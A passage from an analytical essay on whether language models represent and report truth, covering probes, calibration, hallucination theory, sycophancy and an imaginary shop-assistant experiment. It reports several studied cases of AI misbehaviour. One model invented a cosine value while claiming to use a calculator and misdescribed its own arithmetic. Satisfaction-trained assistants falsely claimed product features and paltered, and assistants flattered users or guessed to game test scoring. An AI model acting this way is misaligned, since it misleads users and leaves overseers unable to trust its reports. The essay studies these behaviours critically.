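Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed their statements to separate some of these properties. They included negations, sentences joined by "and" or "or", and comparisons of numbers. Negations are especially useful because they can make a false sentence more probable than a true one. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country. Among negated statements about cities, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63, so a probe that had only learned to detect probable text would have done badly on them.

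Marks and Tegmark also looked for where a model stores the truth of a sentence. They gave a model two solved examples and then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", which the model should complete with "FALSE". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", copied its activations into the first run one position and layer at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the answer towards "TRUE". Copying had a large effect at the name of the city and at the end of the prompt, as expected. It also had a large effect at the last word and full stop of the statement. They think the model stores a judgement of the whole statement there.

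Their probe is very simple. If μ⁺ is the average activation vector for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones, then

$$\boldsymbol{\theta}=\boldsymbol{\mu}^{+}-\boldsymbol{\mu}^{-}$$

points from falsehood to truth, and the score of a new statement is how far its activations lie along θ. Marks and Tegmark report that editing activations along such directions makes a model treat false statements as true, and the reverse.

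In the 13-billion-parameter model, however, the direction for affirmative statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction for negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a network may encode both truth and something like close association, since "Paris" and "France" go together whether or not the sentence says "not". Suppose that association is twice as strong as truth in the activations. A probe trained only on affirmative statements would weight the two in the same proportion, so its score would be the truth value plus twice the association value (the numbers are invented):

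| Statement | Truth | Association | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +2 | +5 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +2 | +3 |

The probe gets both affirmative statements right and both negated ones wrong. This would explain how Levinstein and Herrmann's probes could be worse than chance even though the network encoded truth. Training on both kinds of statement makes association useless as a cue, leaving truth as the remaining cue. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that linear probes trained on affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics and on types of sentence absent from their training data, which fits this explanation.

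The results also depended on model size. The 13-billion-parameter model separated true from false "larger than" statements along one direction and true from false "smaller than" statements along the opposite direction. The 70-billion-parameter model separated both kinds along the same direction.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that predicting text might lead a network to encode truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A web page that has just called Sydney the capital of Australia is more likely than an atlas to get the next capital wrong, so a network can improve its predictions by detecting the first mistake. They trained a one-layer network on artificial text with this property. It memorized individual facts within a few steps of training and only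 much later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions. Experiments on ordinary pretrained models showed a similar pattern.

### Four standards for something like a belief

Even if a probe finds a pattern that matches truth, the pattern may not function as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for judging whether it does, each of which a pattern can meet to varying degrees.

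The first requirement, accuracy, is that the pattern should mostly match the truth on questions where the model ought to know the answer. They ask for true beliefs rather than just reasonable ones because true beliefs would help explain why language models do so well. Accuracy can be tested only on settled questions, so claims about free will or Keynesian economics can't be used.

To be coherent, the pattern must be logically consistent and must not depend on wording. If it marks "Seven is larger than two" as true, it should also mark "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as true. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one.

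The third standard, uniformity, requires the same pattern to encode truth whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein admit they include it partly for practical reasons. A network could track truth in a different way for each subject, but then nobody could tell what it represents as true about a new subject.

Finally, use requires that the model rely on the pattern to produce its text. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If editing the model's representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false makes it recommend the newspaper, the model was probably using that representation. Use is hard to test in general because a deceptive model would need accurate beliefs as much as an honest one, but would act on them differently.

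*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested language models against all four standards. It trained linear probes on the activations of layers and of single attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering them along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, which meets the standard of use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. Probes on attention heads gave particularly good results.

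The result for use matters most to the dispute about bullshit because it connects the internal distinction to what the model does. The result for uniformity is easier to get, because training a probe on many subjects favors any direction that works in all of them, even if the network relies on a separate one for each. We would expect moderate coherence if Soru is partly right that models have views about phrasings.

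*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence for Soru's view. The researchers altered statements by adding typing errors or unusual punctuation, negating them, translating them into French or Spanish, or using the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They tested ten models with up to 70 billion parameters. To measure how well each probe separated true statements from false ones, they calculated the chance that it would score a random true statement above a random false one. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this chance was at least 96 percent on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. It fell as the model assigned lower probability to the altered text, a pattern that held for every family of models and every set of questions.

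The researchers trained new probes on each kind of altered text, so the decline can't be due to probes trained on clean sentences failing to transfer. The decline also occurred when they kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly. It was smaller for some subjects, such as marketing, than for others, such as history, and the amount of training text on a subject didn't explain the difference.

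Many typing errors can make a sentence so unclear that a person couldn't judge whether it was true either. Yoda's word order and competent translation, however, keep the meaning clear. Haller and colleagues' results suggest that these models encode truth, but most clearly for sentences that resemble their training text.

### Truth, plausibility or common agreement?

The sentence "Someone cleaned a cloud" is both false and absurd. A probe that responded to absurdity would classify it correctly, along with many of the false statements on a typical list, such as the claim that hyenas live in fresh water.

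In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that language models encode plausibility. They used sets of sentences describing a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable event, such as chilling a drink with ice, with snow, with fire and with yesterday. For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences between the activations for matching sentences to get a direction like Marks and Tegmark's. In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions sorted new sentences at least as well as the sentences' probabilities did, and often much better.

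The directions also matched people's opinions. Some participants had judged whether various events were possible, and the researchers tried to predict the share who said yes:

| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
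| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

This counts against a narrow text-statistics explanation, since the network had encoded something about clouds and sleep that wasn't reflected in the probability of the sentences. But it also raises a serious alternative explanation for the results of truth probes, which may be detecting plausibility instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark controlled for how probable the text was, but Lepori and colleagues show that plausibility is a different property from probability.

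Plausibility can't explain all of Marks and Tegmark's results. Canada could plausibly have a city called Chicago, and "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" is true but a very strange thing to say. A stricter test would pair surprising truths with ordinary falsehoods. For example, "Venus takes longer to turn once on its axis than to orbit the sun" is true, while "Thallium is a liquid at room temperature" sounds reasonable but is false.

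Common agreement is harder to separate from truth. TruthfulQA helps a little because its false answers are popular misconceptions. Haller and colleagues' probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model separated the test's true answers from its false ones well above chance when the wording was unaltered. A probe that detected only what most people believe should have failed. But the probe had been trained on other questions from the same test, so it could have learned what a myth sounds like or which claims scientists accept.

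No list of statements can rule out that last possibility, because researchers have to label the statements by what experts accept. The same problem arises with people. A geography teacher's opinions about capitals match the atlas as well as they match the world, but we still take them to be opinions about the world. A model tracks the facts if its internal state depends on expert opinion and expert opinion depends on the facts.

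### Calibration

A model could distinguish true statements from false ones and still have no idea which of its own answers to trust. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80 percent confidence, about 80 of them are right. If only 65 are right, the model is overconfident. The usual summary sorts *N* answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

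$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in group *b*. Suppose that 65 of 100 answers are right at 80 percent confidence and 58 of another 100 are right at 60 percent. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.02, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.085.

A model can be well calibrated without distinguishing true statements from false ones. On a test where half the statements are true, for example, a model that gave every statement a 50 percent probability of being true would be perfectly calibrated.

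In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. The larger ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether that answer was true. The probability the model gave to "True" helped predict whether the answer was right. Haller and colleagues later found that this measure degraded even more than probes did when the wording was changed.

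Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate, before answering, how likely they were to get a question right. This ability carried over partly to new subjects, though the estimates were less well calibrated. The estimates also rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer, which suggests they depended on more than the question's subject.

Post-training can make a model's calibration worse. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an expected calibration error of 0.007 for the pretrained model on a set of multiple-choice questions, and 0.074 after post-training. The model may still retain the information needed for good calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human ratings looked badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. With two possible answers, that adjustment lowers a confidence of 99 percent to about 86 percent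 without changing the ranking of the answers.

More recent work has looked at whether models decline to answer when they should. In September 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, argued that common tests teach models to guess, because a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". They propose giving one point for a right answer, none for declining, and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a mistake. A model that is right with probability *p* then gains from answering only if

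$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

which is true exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a mistake costs three points, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure.

OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short, difficult factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1 percent of the questions and got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent and got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. It avoided most of o4-mini's errors while giving only slightly fewer correct answers. It could do this only by having some information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

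### Features for known and unknown names

In 2024, Javier Ferrando and colleagues examined whether Google's Gemma 2 models internally represent which names they can recall facts about. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models about athletes, films, cities and songs, and sorted the names by whether the models could recall facts about them. In all four categories, some features were active mainly on names the models could recall facts about, and others mainly on names they couldn't.

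When the researchers strengthened the "known" feature during a question about an invented athlete, the chat model tended to make up an answer instead of declining. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline questions about famous people. The features came from the base model, which had not yet learned to decline questions, so post-training apparently used a distinction the model had learned in pretraining.

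Recognizing a name is different from knowing the answer to a question about it. Someone may know exactly who Napoleon was but not know what he ate on his tenth birthday. So a feature for familiar names will be a useful but imperfect guide to whether an answer is true.

### The default answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, traced how such features work together in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, used it to graph which features influenced which others, and checked the graph by editing features in the real model. For example, when the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California,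 the model answered "Sacramento", which a direct association between "Dallas" and "Austin" would not explain.

They then asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is an invented name, and the model answered that it couldn't find a record of him. The graph showed that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the default ones and let the model answer "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

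The circuit can misfire without any editing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The researchers think his name was familiar enough to suppress the default, so the model made a plausible guess even though it couldn't recall a paper of his.

This circuit makes it difficult to say that the model's output is indifferent to truth. In an invented example, a model gets 100 questions about familiar names, of which it would answer 90 correctly, and 100 about unfamiliar names, of which it would guess 5 correctly. If it always answered, it would give 95 correct answers and 105 wrong ones. If it declines 90 percent of the questions about unfamiliar names, it still gives about 95 percent of those correct answers but only about 19 percent of the wrong ones. A reader who knows none of the names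 would find all the answers equally convincing. The model is therefore more likely to give a true answer than an equally convincing false one, which the definition of indifference rules out.

As a critic could point out, this circuit assesses names rather than statements, which explains the mistake about Karpathy. But people also decline to answer when they don't recognize a name, without considering and rejecting each possible answer. Fisher wrote that, as far as we know, language models don't assess the truth of their output. Given the truth probes and this circuit, that claim is much too strong. The same evidence counts against Shanahan's stronger claim that a model's mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth.

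Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their evidence shows that such a mechanism exists in one model, but doesn't show how often it controls the answer.

### A case of bullshit

The same study contains the best evidence for the other side. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to work out five times the square root of 0.64, rounded down, step by step, the features matched the steps the model wrote, which were to find the square root, 0.8, and multiply it by 5 to get 4.

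The researchers then replaced the square root with the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't easily calculate. The model gave a value and wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one. They found no sign in the graph that the model had calculated the cosine. They describe this as bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, because the model made up an answer without regard for the truth.

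In a third version, the user mentioned having worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model now worked backwards. The next step would be to multiply by 5, so it needed a cosine of 0.8, and that is the value it wrote. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. (In radians the cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3.)

The label fits the second case well. The value the model gave didn't depend on the actual cosine, and its remark about a calculator misrepresented where the value came from, which is close to Frankfurt's stronger notion of bullshit. The third case is less like bullshit than it seems, because the model carefully tracked what would make the steps consistent. The model resembles the liar who fits a falsehood in among other facts, except that nothing suggests it had the correct value and was hiding it.

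Hicks and colleagues hold that a chatbot bullshits even when it is right, because it produces every answer in the same way. These cases support a narrower charge. This model predicts one token at a time in both cases, but it calculated the square root that it gave correctly and answered the cosine question without calculating the cosine. That difference affects whether an answer depends on the facts.

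A reader couldn't see this difference in the text, and asking the model wouldn't reliably reveal it. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

A model's internal state can also affect its behaviour without being accurate. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang, 2025) examines when models retract wrong answers. They did so only when an internal state, which Yang calls a belief, marked the answer as wrong while they were producing it. Steering that state changed how often they retracted. But the state often conflicted with the same models' answers to direct factual questions, so a model could have the information that its answer was wrong and still not retract it. Further training on examples made the internal state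 more accurate, and the models then retracted more of their mistakes.

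## Whether training makes models say what they represent as true

A model can internally represent an answer as wrong and still give it. How often this happens depends partly on what its developers rewarded, which differs at each stage of training.

### Pretraining and facts that appear only once

Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of text. People often write sentences like "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday", so a good predictor should give such sentences some probability. But a sentence like this is almost certainly false if a program made it up. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts text well enough must state some falsehoods, even if its training text contained none.

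The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could work out from other facts. It also uses "calibrated" in a special sense. If a model produces each of a group of statements with a probability of one in a million, those statements should also have an average frequency of one in a million in real text. With a probability of at least 99 percent, the share of false statements in the model's output is then at least

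$$\widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\times\text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of training documents, and the first term is the number of facts that appear in exactly one document, divided by *n*.

As an invented example, suppose a million documents each name one village mayor, 200,000 of those facts appear only once, and there are 100,000 plausible false statements about mayors for every true one. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is 0.2 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 0.19, so at least 19 percent of its statements about mayors will be false.

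The first term comes from a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to see new ones, and the share of her sightings that are of species seen only once estimates the chance that her next bird will be of a new species. Similarly, about a fifth of future documents would name a mayor missing from the training text. A calibrated model has to devote about a fifth of its output to such mayors, but it can't distinguish the few true statements about them from the many false ones.

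The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that its documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, and that the model writes without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala expect more realistic conditions to produce more errors, so these simplifications do little to weaken the result. A more important assumption is that, after training, every statement missing from the text is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for facts about people's lunches or obscure mayors, but wrong for arithmetic. It is also wrong for geography if a network encodes where cities are, because the network could then correctly compare the latitudes of two capitals that no document compares. The theorem sets a limit where there is no pattern to encode, so it doesn't count against the fact-encoding explanation.

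Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the framework defines truth only by what the source of the text could contain. If a forum always called Sydney the capital of Australia, a model trained on it would count as hallucinating when it wrote "Canberra".

Despite their title, Kalai and Vempala deny that hallucination is inevitable. A model that always writes "I don't know" states no falsehoods, though it predicts text very badly. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes experiments that reduced hallucination by making models less calibrated, so that they favoured facts they had learned well. Das and Srivastava show that giving up calibration isn't enough by itself to prevent hallucination. Within the framework, any model that gives a significant share of its probability to statements outside its training text will almost certainly produce some falsehoods.

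A pretrained model that makes up a mayor's name isn't necessarily contradicting anything it encodes. Spreading probability over many surnames is a reasonable way to represent not having the answer, but the reader sees only the surname that the program samples.

### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it can't identify the mayor. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual tests discourage this because they penalize a wrong answer no more than "I don't know".

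For example, suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It is fairly sure of 40 answers, 90 percent of which are right, and has only a hunch about the other 60, of which 10 percent are right. It could answer everything or decline the 60:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with 3 points off per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 42 | 58 | 0 | 42 | −132 |
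| Declines when unsure | 36 | 4 | 60 | 36 | 24 |

The guesser scores six points higher under ordinary grading, although it makes more than fourteen times as many mistakes. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing made-up facts.

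They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can answer only when the risk is worth taking. This is better than changing the grading without telling the model, because the right level of caution depends on the situation. A wrong guess does little harm in a pub quiz but could kill someone if the question is how many people a lift can carry.

The argument is strongest as an account of incentives. Evaluations influence models indirectly, because developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by test scores. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. But if developers use the same all-or-nothing grading as a reward during training, the incentive to guess acts on the model directly.

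### How often recent models are wrong

In February 2026 the same researchers gave four leading models the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. One question asks in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report scores with and without a penalty for mistakes, from which the following percentages can be worked out:

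| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong after a consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 20 |

In the table, Claude Opus 4.5 had the fewest right answers, but it gave about a third fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 because it declined to answer far more often. A model's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how often it answers wrongly. The questions are deliberately difficult, so these are not error rates for everyday use, and the developers have since released newer models.

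In the consistency check, each model answered a question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. This removed a third to two-thirds of the errors but also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points. The models therefore had usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but it hadn't affected their first answers enough.

The models declined more often when told the penalty for a mistake, but not often enough. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

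The researchers also repeated OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini with the more cautious GPT-5-mini. In its default setting, GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent of the questions right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini got 20.6 percent right. When told in the question that there was no penalty for guessing, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8 percent right, slightly more than o4-mini.

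By default, about 43 percent of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were right. When instructed to guess, it answered another 62 percent of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right. It had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong, so in this case information about which questions it could answer correctly did govern what it said.

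### A shop assistant trained to please

Human ratings raise a different problem, because raters can reward an answer for saying what they want to hear. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in an imaginary online shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as an OLED television, but can see only the prices of three products. A language model acts as the shop's assistant and has a list of the products' features.

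The researchers changed what the list said about the cheapest product: it had the feature, it lacked the feature, or the list didn't specify. The 3,600 test conversations were otherwise the same. A second language model then judged whether the assistant had claimed that the feature was present. They tested two small models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. For Llama-3-8b, the assistant claimed the feature was present in the following percentages of conversations:

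| What the assistant's list said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The results for Llama-2-7b were similar. Customers gave the trained assistant the top rating more than 80 percent of the time.

Before training, Llama-3-8b was about 7.4 times as likely to say "yes" when the product had the feature as when it lacked it. A customer who initially thought both equally likely could therefore be 88 percent confident that the product had the feature after hearing "yes". After training, the ratio was only 1.4, so a "yes" should raise the customer's confidence only to 59 percent. The assistant's answer had lost most of its value as evidence, although the assistant had access to the facts throughout.

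Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading language. After training, the largest increases were in unsupported claims and in "paltering", or misleading people with true statements. In one example, an assistant selling a risky fund mentions its strong past returns but not the risk. Paltering also became more harmful, with its estimated effect on how well customers' choices turned out going from −0.49 to −0.89.

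### The Bullshit Index

To measure indifference to truth, Liang and colleagues compare what a model claims with what it appears to believe. For each statement, *p* is the probability that the model gives to its being true when it answers a multiple-choice question, and *y* is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims the statement is false. The Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI}=1-|r|,\qquad r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

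where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs for statements claimed to be true and false, σ<sub>*p*</sub> is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements claimed to be true. The quantity *r* is the correlation between belief and claim.

Three hypothetical speakers have beliefs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 in the same four statements. The honest speaker claims that the first two are true and the others false. Her μ₁ is 0.9, her μ₀ is 0.1 and σ<sub>*p*</sub> is 0.4, so *r* is 1 and her index is 0. The consistent liar makes the opposite claims, so his *r* is −1. His index is also 0, because his claims depend on his beliefs just as closely as hers do. The third speaker claims that the first and third statements are true and the others false. His average belief is 0.5 both for the statements he calls true and for those he calls false, so *r* is 0 and his index is 1. This matches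 Frankfurt's distinction between the liar, who attends to the truth, and the bullshitter, who doesn't.

After training, the index rose by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355), but the models' measured beliefs did not become much less accurate. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it.

However, the index can also rise when a speaker simply lowers her standard of evidence. Suppose her beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If she says "yes" whenever her belief is above 0.5, her index is 0.13. If she says "yes" whenever it is above 0.1, her index is 0.48, though she still consults her belief every time. That difference is larger than the whole rise in the experiment. (The index also breaks down for a perfect yes-man. If every claim is "yes", there is no μ₀ to calculate.)

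The results for Llama-3-8b look partly like a lower standard. The trained assistant seldom answered that a product lacked the feature, but it did so in 25.8 percent of cases where this was true and only 1.2 percent of cases where the product had the feature. A "no" was therefore still very good evidence that the feature was missing. If the answers had been completely indifferent to the truth, "no" would have been equally common in both cases, so the assistant's behavior was bad for the customer but not pure bullshit.

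Liang and colleagues also report indexes of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on a set of sales and advice conversations. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they come only from conversations in which the model had unfavourable information to disclose, so the right claim was always of the same kind. When the correct answer varies so little, even an honest model's claims will show little correlation with its beliefs. Many of the prompts also told the model to sell something, so much of the indifference to truth came from whoever wrote those instructions. For example, when asked about a used car with engine misfires, GPT-4o-mini praised its "vibrant color" and mentioned the misfires as a possible easy fix.

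### Is the first token a belief?

The index treats the probability of the first token in a multiple-choice answer as the model's belief. Anyone with access to the probabilities can measure this, but there are reasons to doubt that it reflects what the model believes.

Post-training can change token probabilities without changing what a network encodes. GPT-4 became much less calibrated after post-training. One of Anthropic's models had a similar loss of calibration, which raising the temperature largely fixed. The index relies on token probabilities, so training may change it even if what the network encodes stays the same. Haller and colleagues also found that the probability a model assigns to "True" was even more sensitive to wording than truth probes were.

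Token probabilities can be accurate about words but carry no information about facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of an old trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Its token probabilities are naturally well calibrated, but it mostly writes gibberish. Multiple-choice questions avoid much of this problem by reducing each answer to a single letter.

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question is also output. If the model tells a customer that a television has an OLED screen but gives the opposite answer to a multiple-choice question, the conflict alone doesn't show which answer is its belief and which is bullshit. A better test would be a truth probe, which reads from the model's internal state whether it represents a claim as true, particularly if editing that state changed what the model told the customer.

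The main result doesn't depend on any measure of belief. Liang and colleagues also compared the assistant's claims directly with its list of features, using a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. Training for satisfaction reduced the association from 0.575 to 0.269. This shows that such training can weaken the link between a model's claims and the information it has been given, though it is harder to establish whether the model believed that information.

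It is also unclear how far the result applies to commercial chatbots. The experiment used small models and a deliberately narrow goal, while commercial developers combine satisfaction with other goals, including accuracy. In the set of sales and advice conversations, each of the four kinds of misleading language became only 8 to 10 percent more common.

### Sycophancy and the polite liar

A model is sycophantic when it gives up accuracy to agree with users or flatter them. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found sycophancy in five commercial assistants, which often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. Data on human preferences helped explain this behavior. Raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched a user's views, and they sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

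In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users, and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users' immediate reactions had favoured the update, but the company also applied other standards, which shows that user approval is not the only influence on how a model behaves.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that models trained on human ratings are indifferent to truth because raters reward fluency, helpfulness and a pleasant tone. It says that "truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in the rewards pushes the model towards true statements. In one example, a user asks a chatbot for the time in Tokyo, and it answers that it is 3:47 in the afternoon. When the user asks whether it is sure, the chatbot admits that it can't access the current time. That information was already available and should have prevented the first answer,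 but it had no effect until the user asked.

DeVilling's evidence consists mostly of such examples, and his claim about rewards is too strong. Suppose a rater notices a mistake with probability *d* and then takes *c* points off. A true answer earns on average *dc* points more than an equally convincing false one, so truth makes no difference to the reward only if raters never notice mistakes. They may almost never notice a mistake about who was mayor of a village in 1931, but they do notice mistakes about the capital of France. Training on human ratings also made GPT-4 much better at rejecting popular misconceptions, which would be hard to explain if truth made no difference to its rewards.

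A better version of the argument compares the cost of a mistake with the cost of admitting uncertainty. Suppose raters take *h* points off an answer for hedging. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a confident answer earns more than a hedged one when

$$(1-p)\,d\,c<h$$

Let *c* be 1 and *h* be 0.2. If raters notice 80 percent of mistakes, the model should answer confidently only when it is more than 75 percent sure. If they notice only 10 percent, a confident answer gets a better rating on average even when it is certain to be wrong. The same raters would thus teach a model to be careful about subjects they know and to bluff about the rest. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) supports the assumption that hedging lowers ratings, reporting that annotators often prefer confident answers and that reward models (networks trained to predict the ratings) inherit this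 preference.

DeVilling is also right that good calibration doesn't make a model's statements honest. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it writes "The answer is X" every time, a reader who trusts it will be wrong 15 times. An honest model would need to state its uncertainty.

### What a checker rewards

Hicks and colleagues' argument from design assumes that developers build chatbots to convince people, but persuasive writing has no effect on a program that checks answers. A proof checker tests only whether the steps are valid, however elegant or clumsy the proof is. In terms of the inequality above, it detects every mistake that its criterion covers and gives no credit for tone.

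Training that rewards answers checked for correctness can make a large difference. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which the company made from the same base model largely through this kind of training, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The researchers use this example to show that some false answers come from a poor method rather than missing facts.

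So the premise that models are designed only to convince is false for models with this kind of training. But they may still say things they don't represent as true, because a checker usually tests only the final result and not the text around it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have used a calculator that it didn't have, a checker that tested only the number would not have detected the false claim.

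Checkers can also reward guessing if they use the all-or-nothing grading that Kalai and colleagues criticize. This grading pushes a model to find the answer most likely to be true, but not to reveal how likely it is. To discourage guessing, developers would have to add a penalty for mistakes or a reward for declining to answer.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of speech that must meet a standard other than convincing an audience. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks that each step follows from the previous ones. According to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, an article in The Next Web, the company says that results without such a proof could contain errors.

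When a manuscript has a Lean proof, readers don't need to find its prose convincing. They still need to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, because a correct proof of a slightly different theorem would also pass Lean's check. If the two match, there is very little room for bullshit about whether the theorem is true. It would also be odd to say that a system that produces hundreds of such proofs gets things right only incidentally.

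We can't tell from the published proofs how often the model was wrong. If it wrote thousands of false proofs and Lean rejected them, much of the collection's accuracy would be due to the checker. To judge the model itself, we would need to know how many attempts failed and whether it could predict which ones would fail.

Mathematicians have to read the manuscripts that have no formal proof, and they can miss a small gap in a long argument. These manuscripts could provide a useful test of whether the model's habit of getting proofs right carries over to work that no program has checked. Few serious errors would mean that it does, while many would mean that the model's reliability depended on the checker. Until experts have read the manuscripts, the unverified results should count as claims.

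### Questions without an answer key

The SimpleQA results suggest that the benefits of training on checked answers don't automatically carry over to other questions. The four models in the February 2026 test are all reasoning models, yet each answered 28 to 47 percent of the questions incorrectly. The older o4-mini, also a reasoning model, guessed at almost every question.

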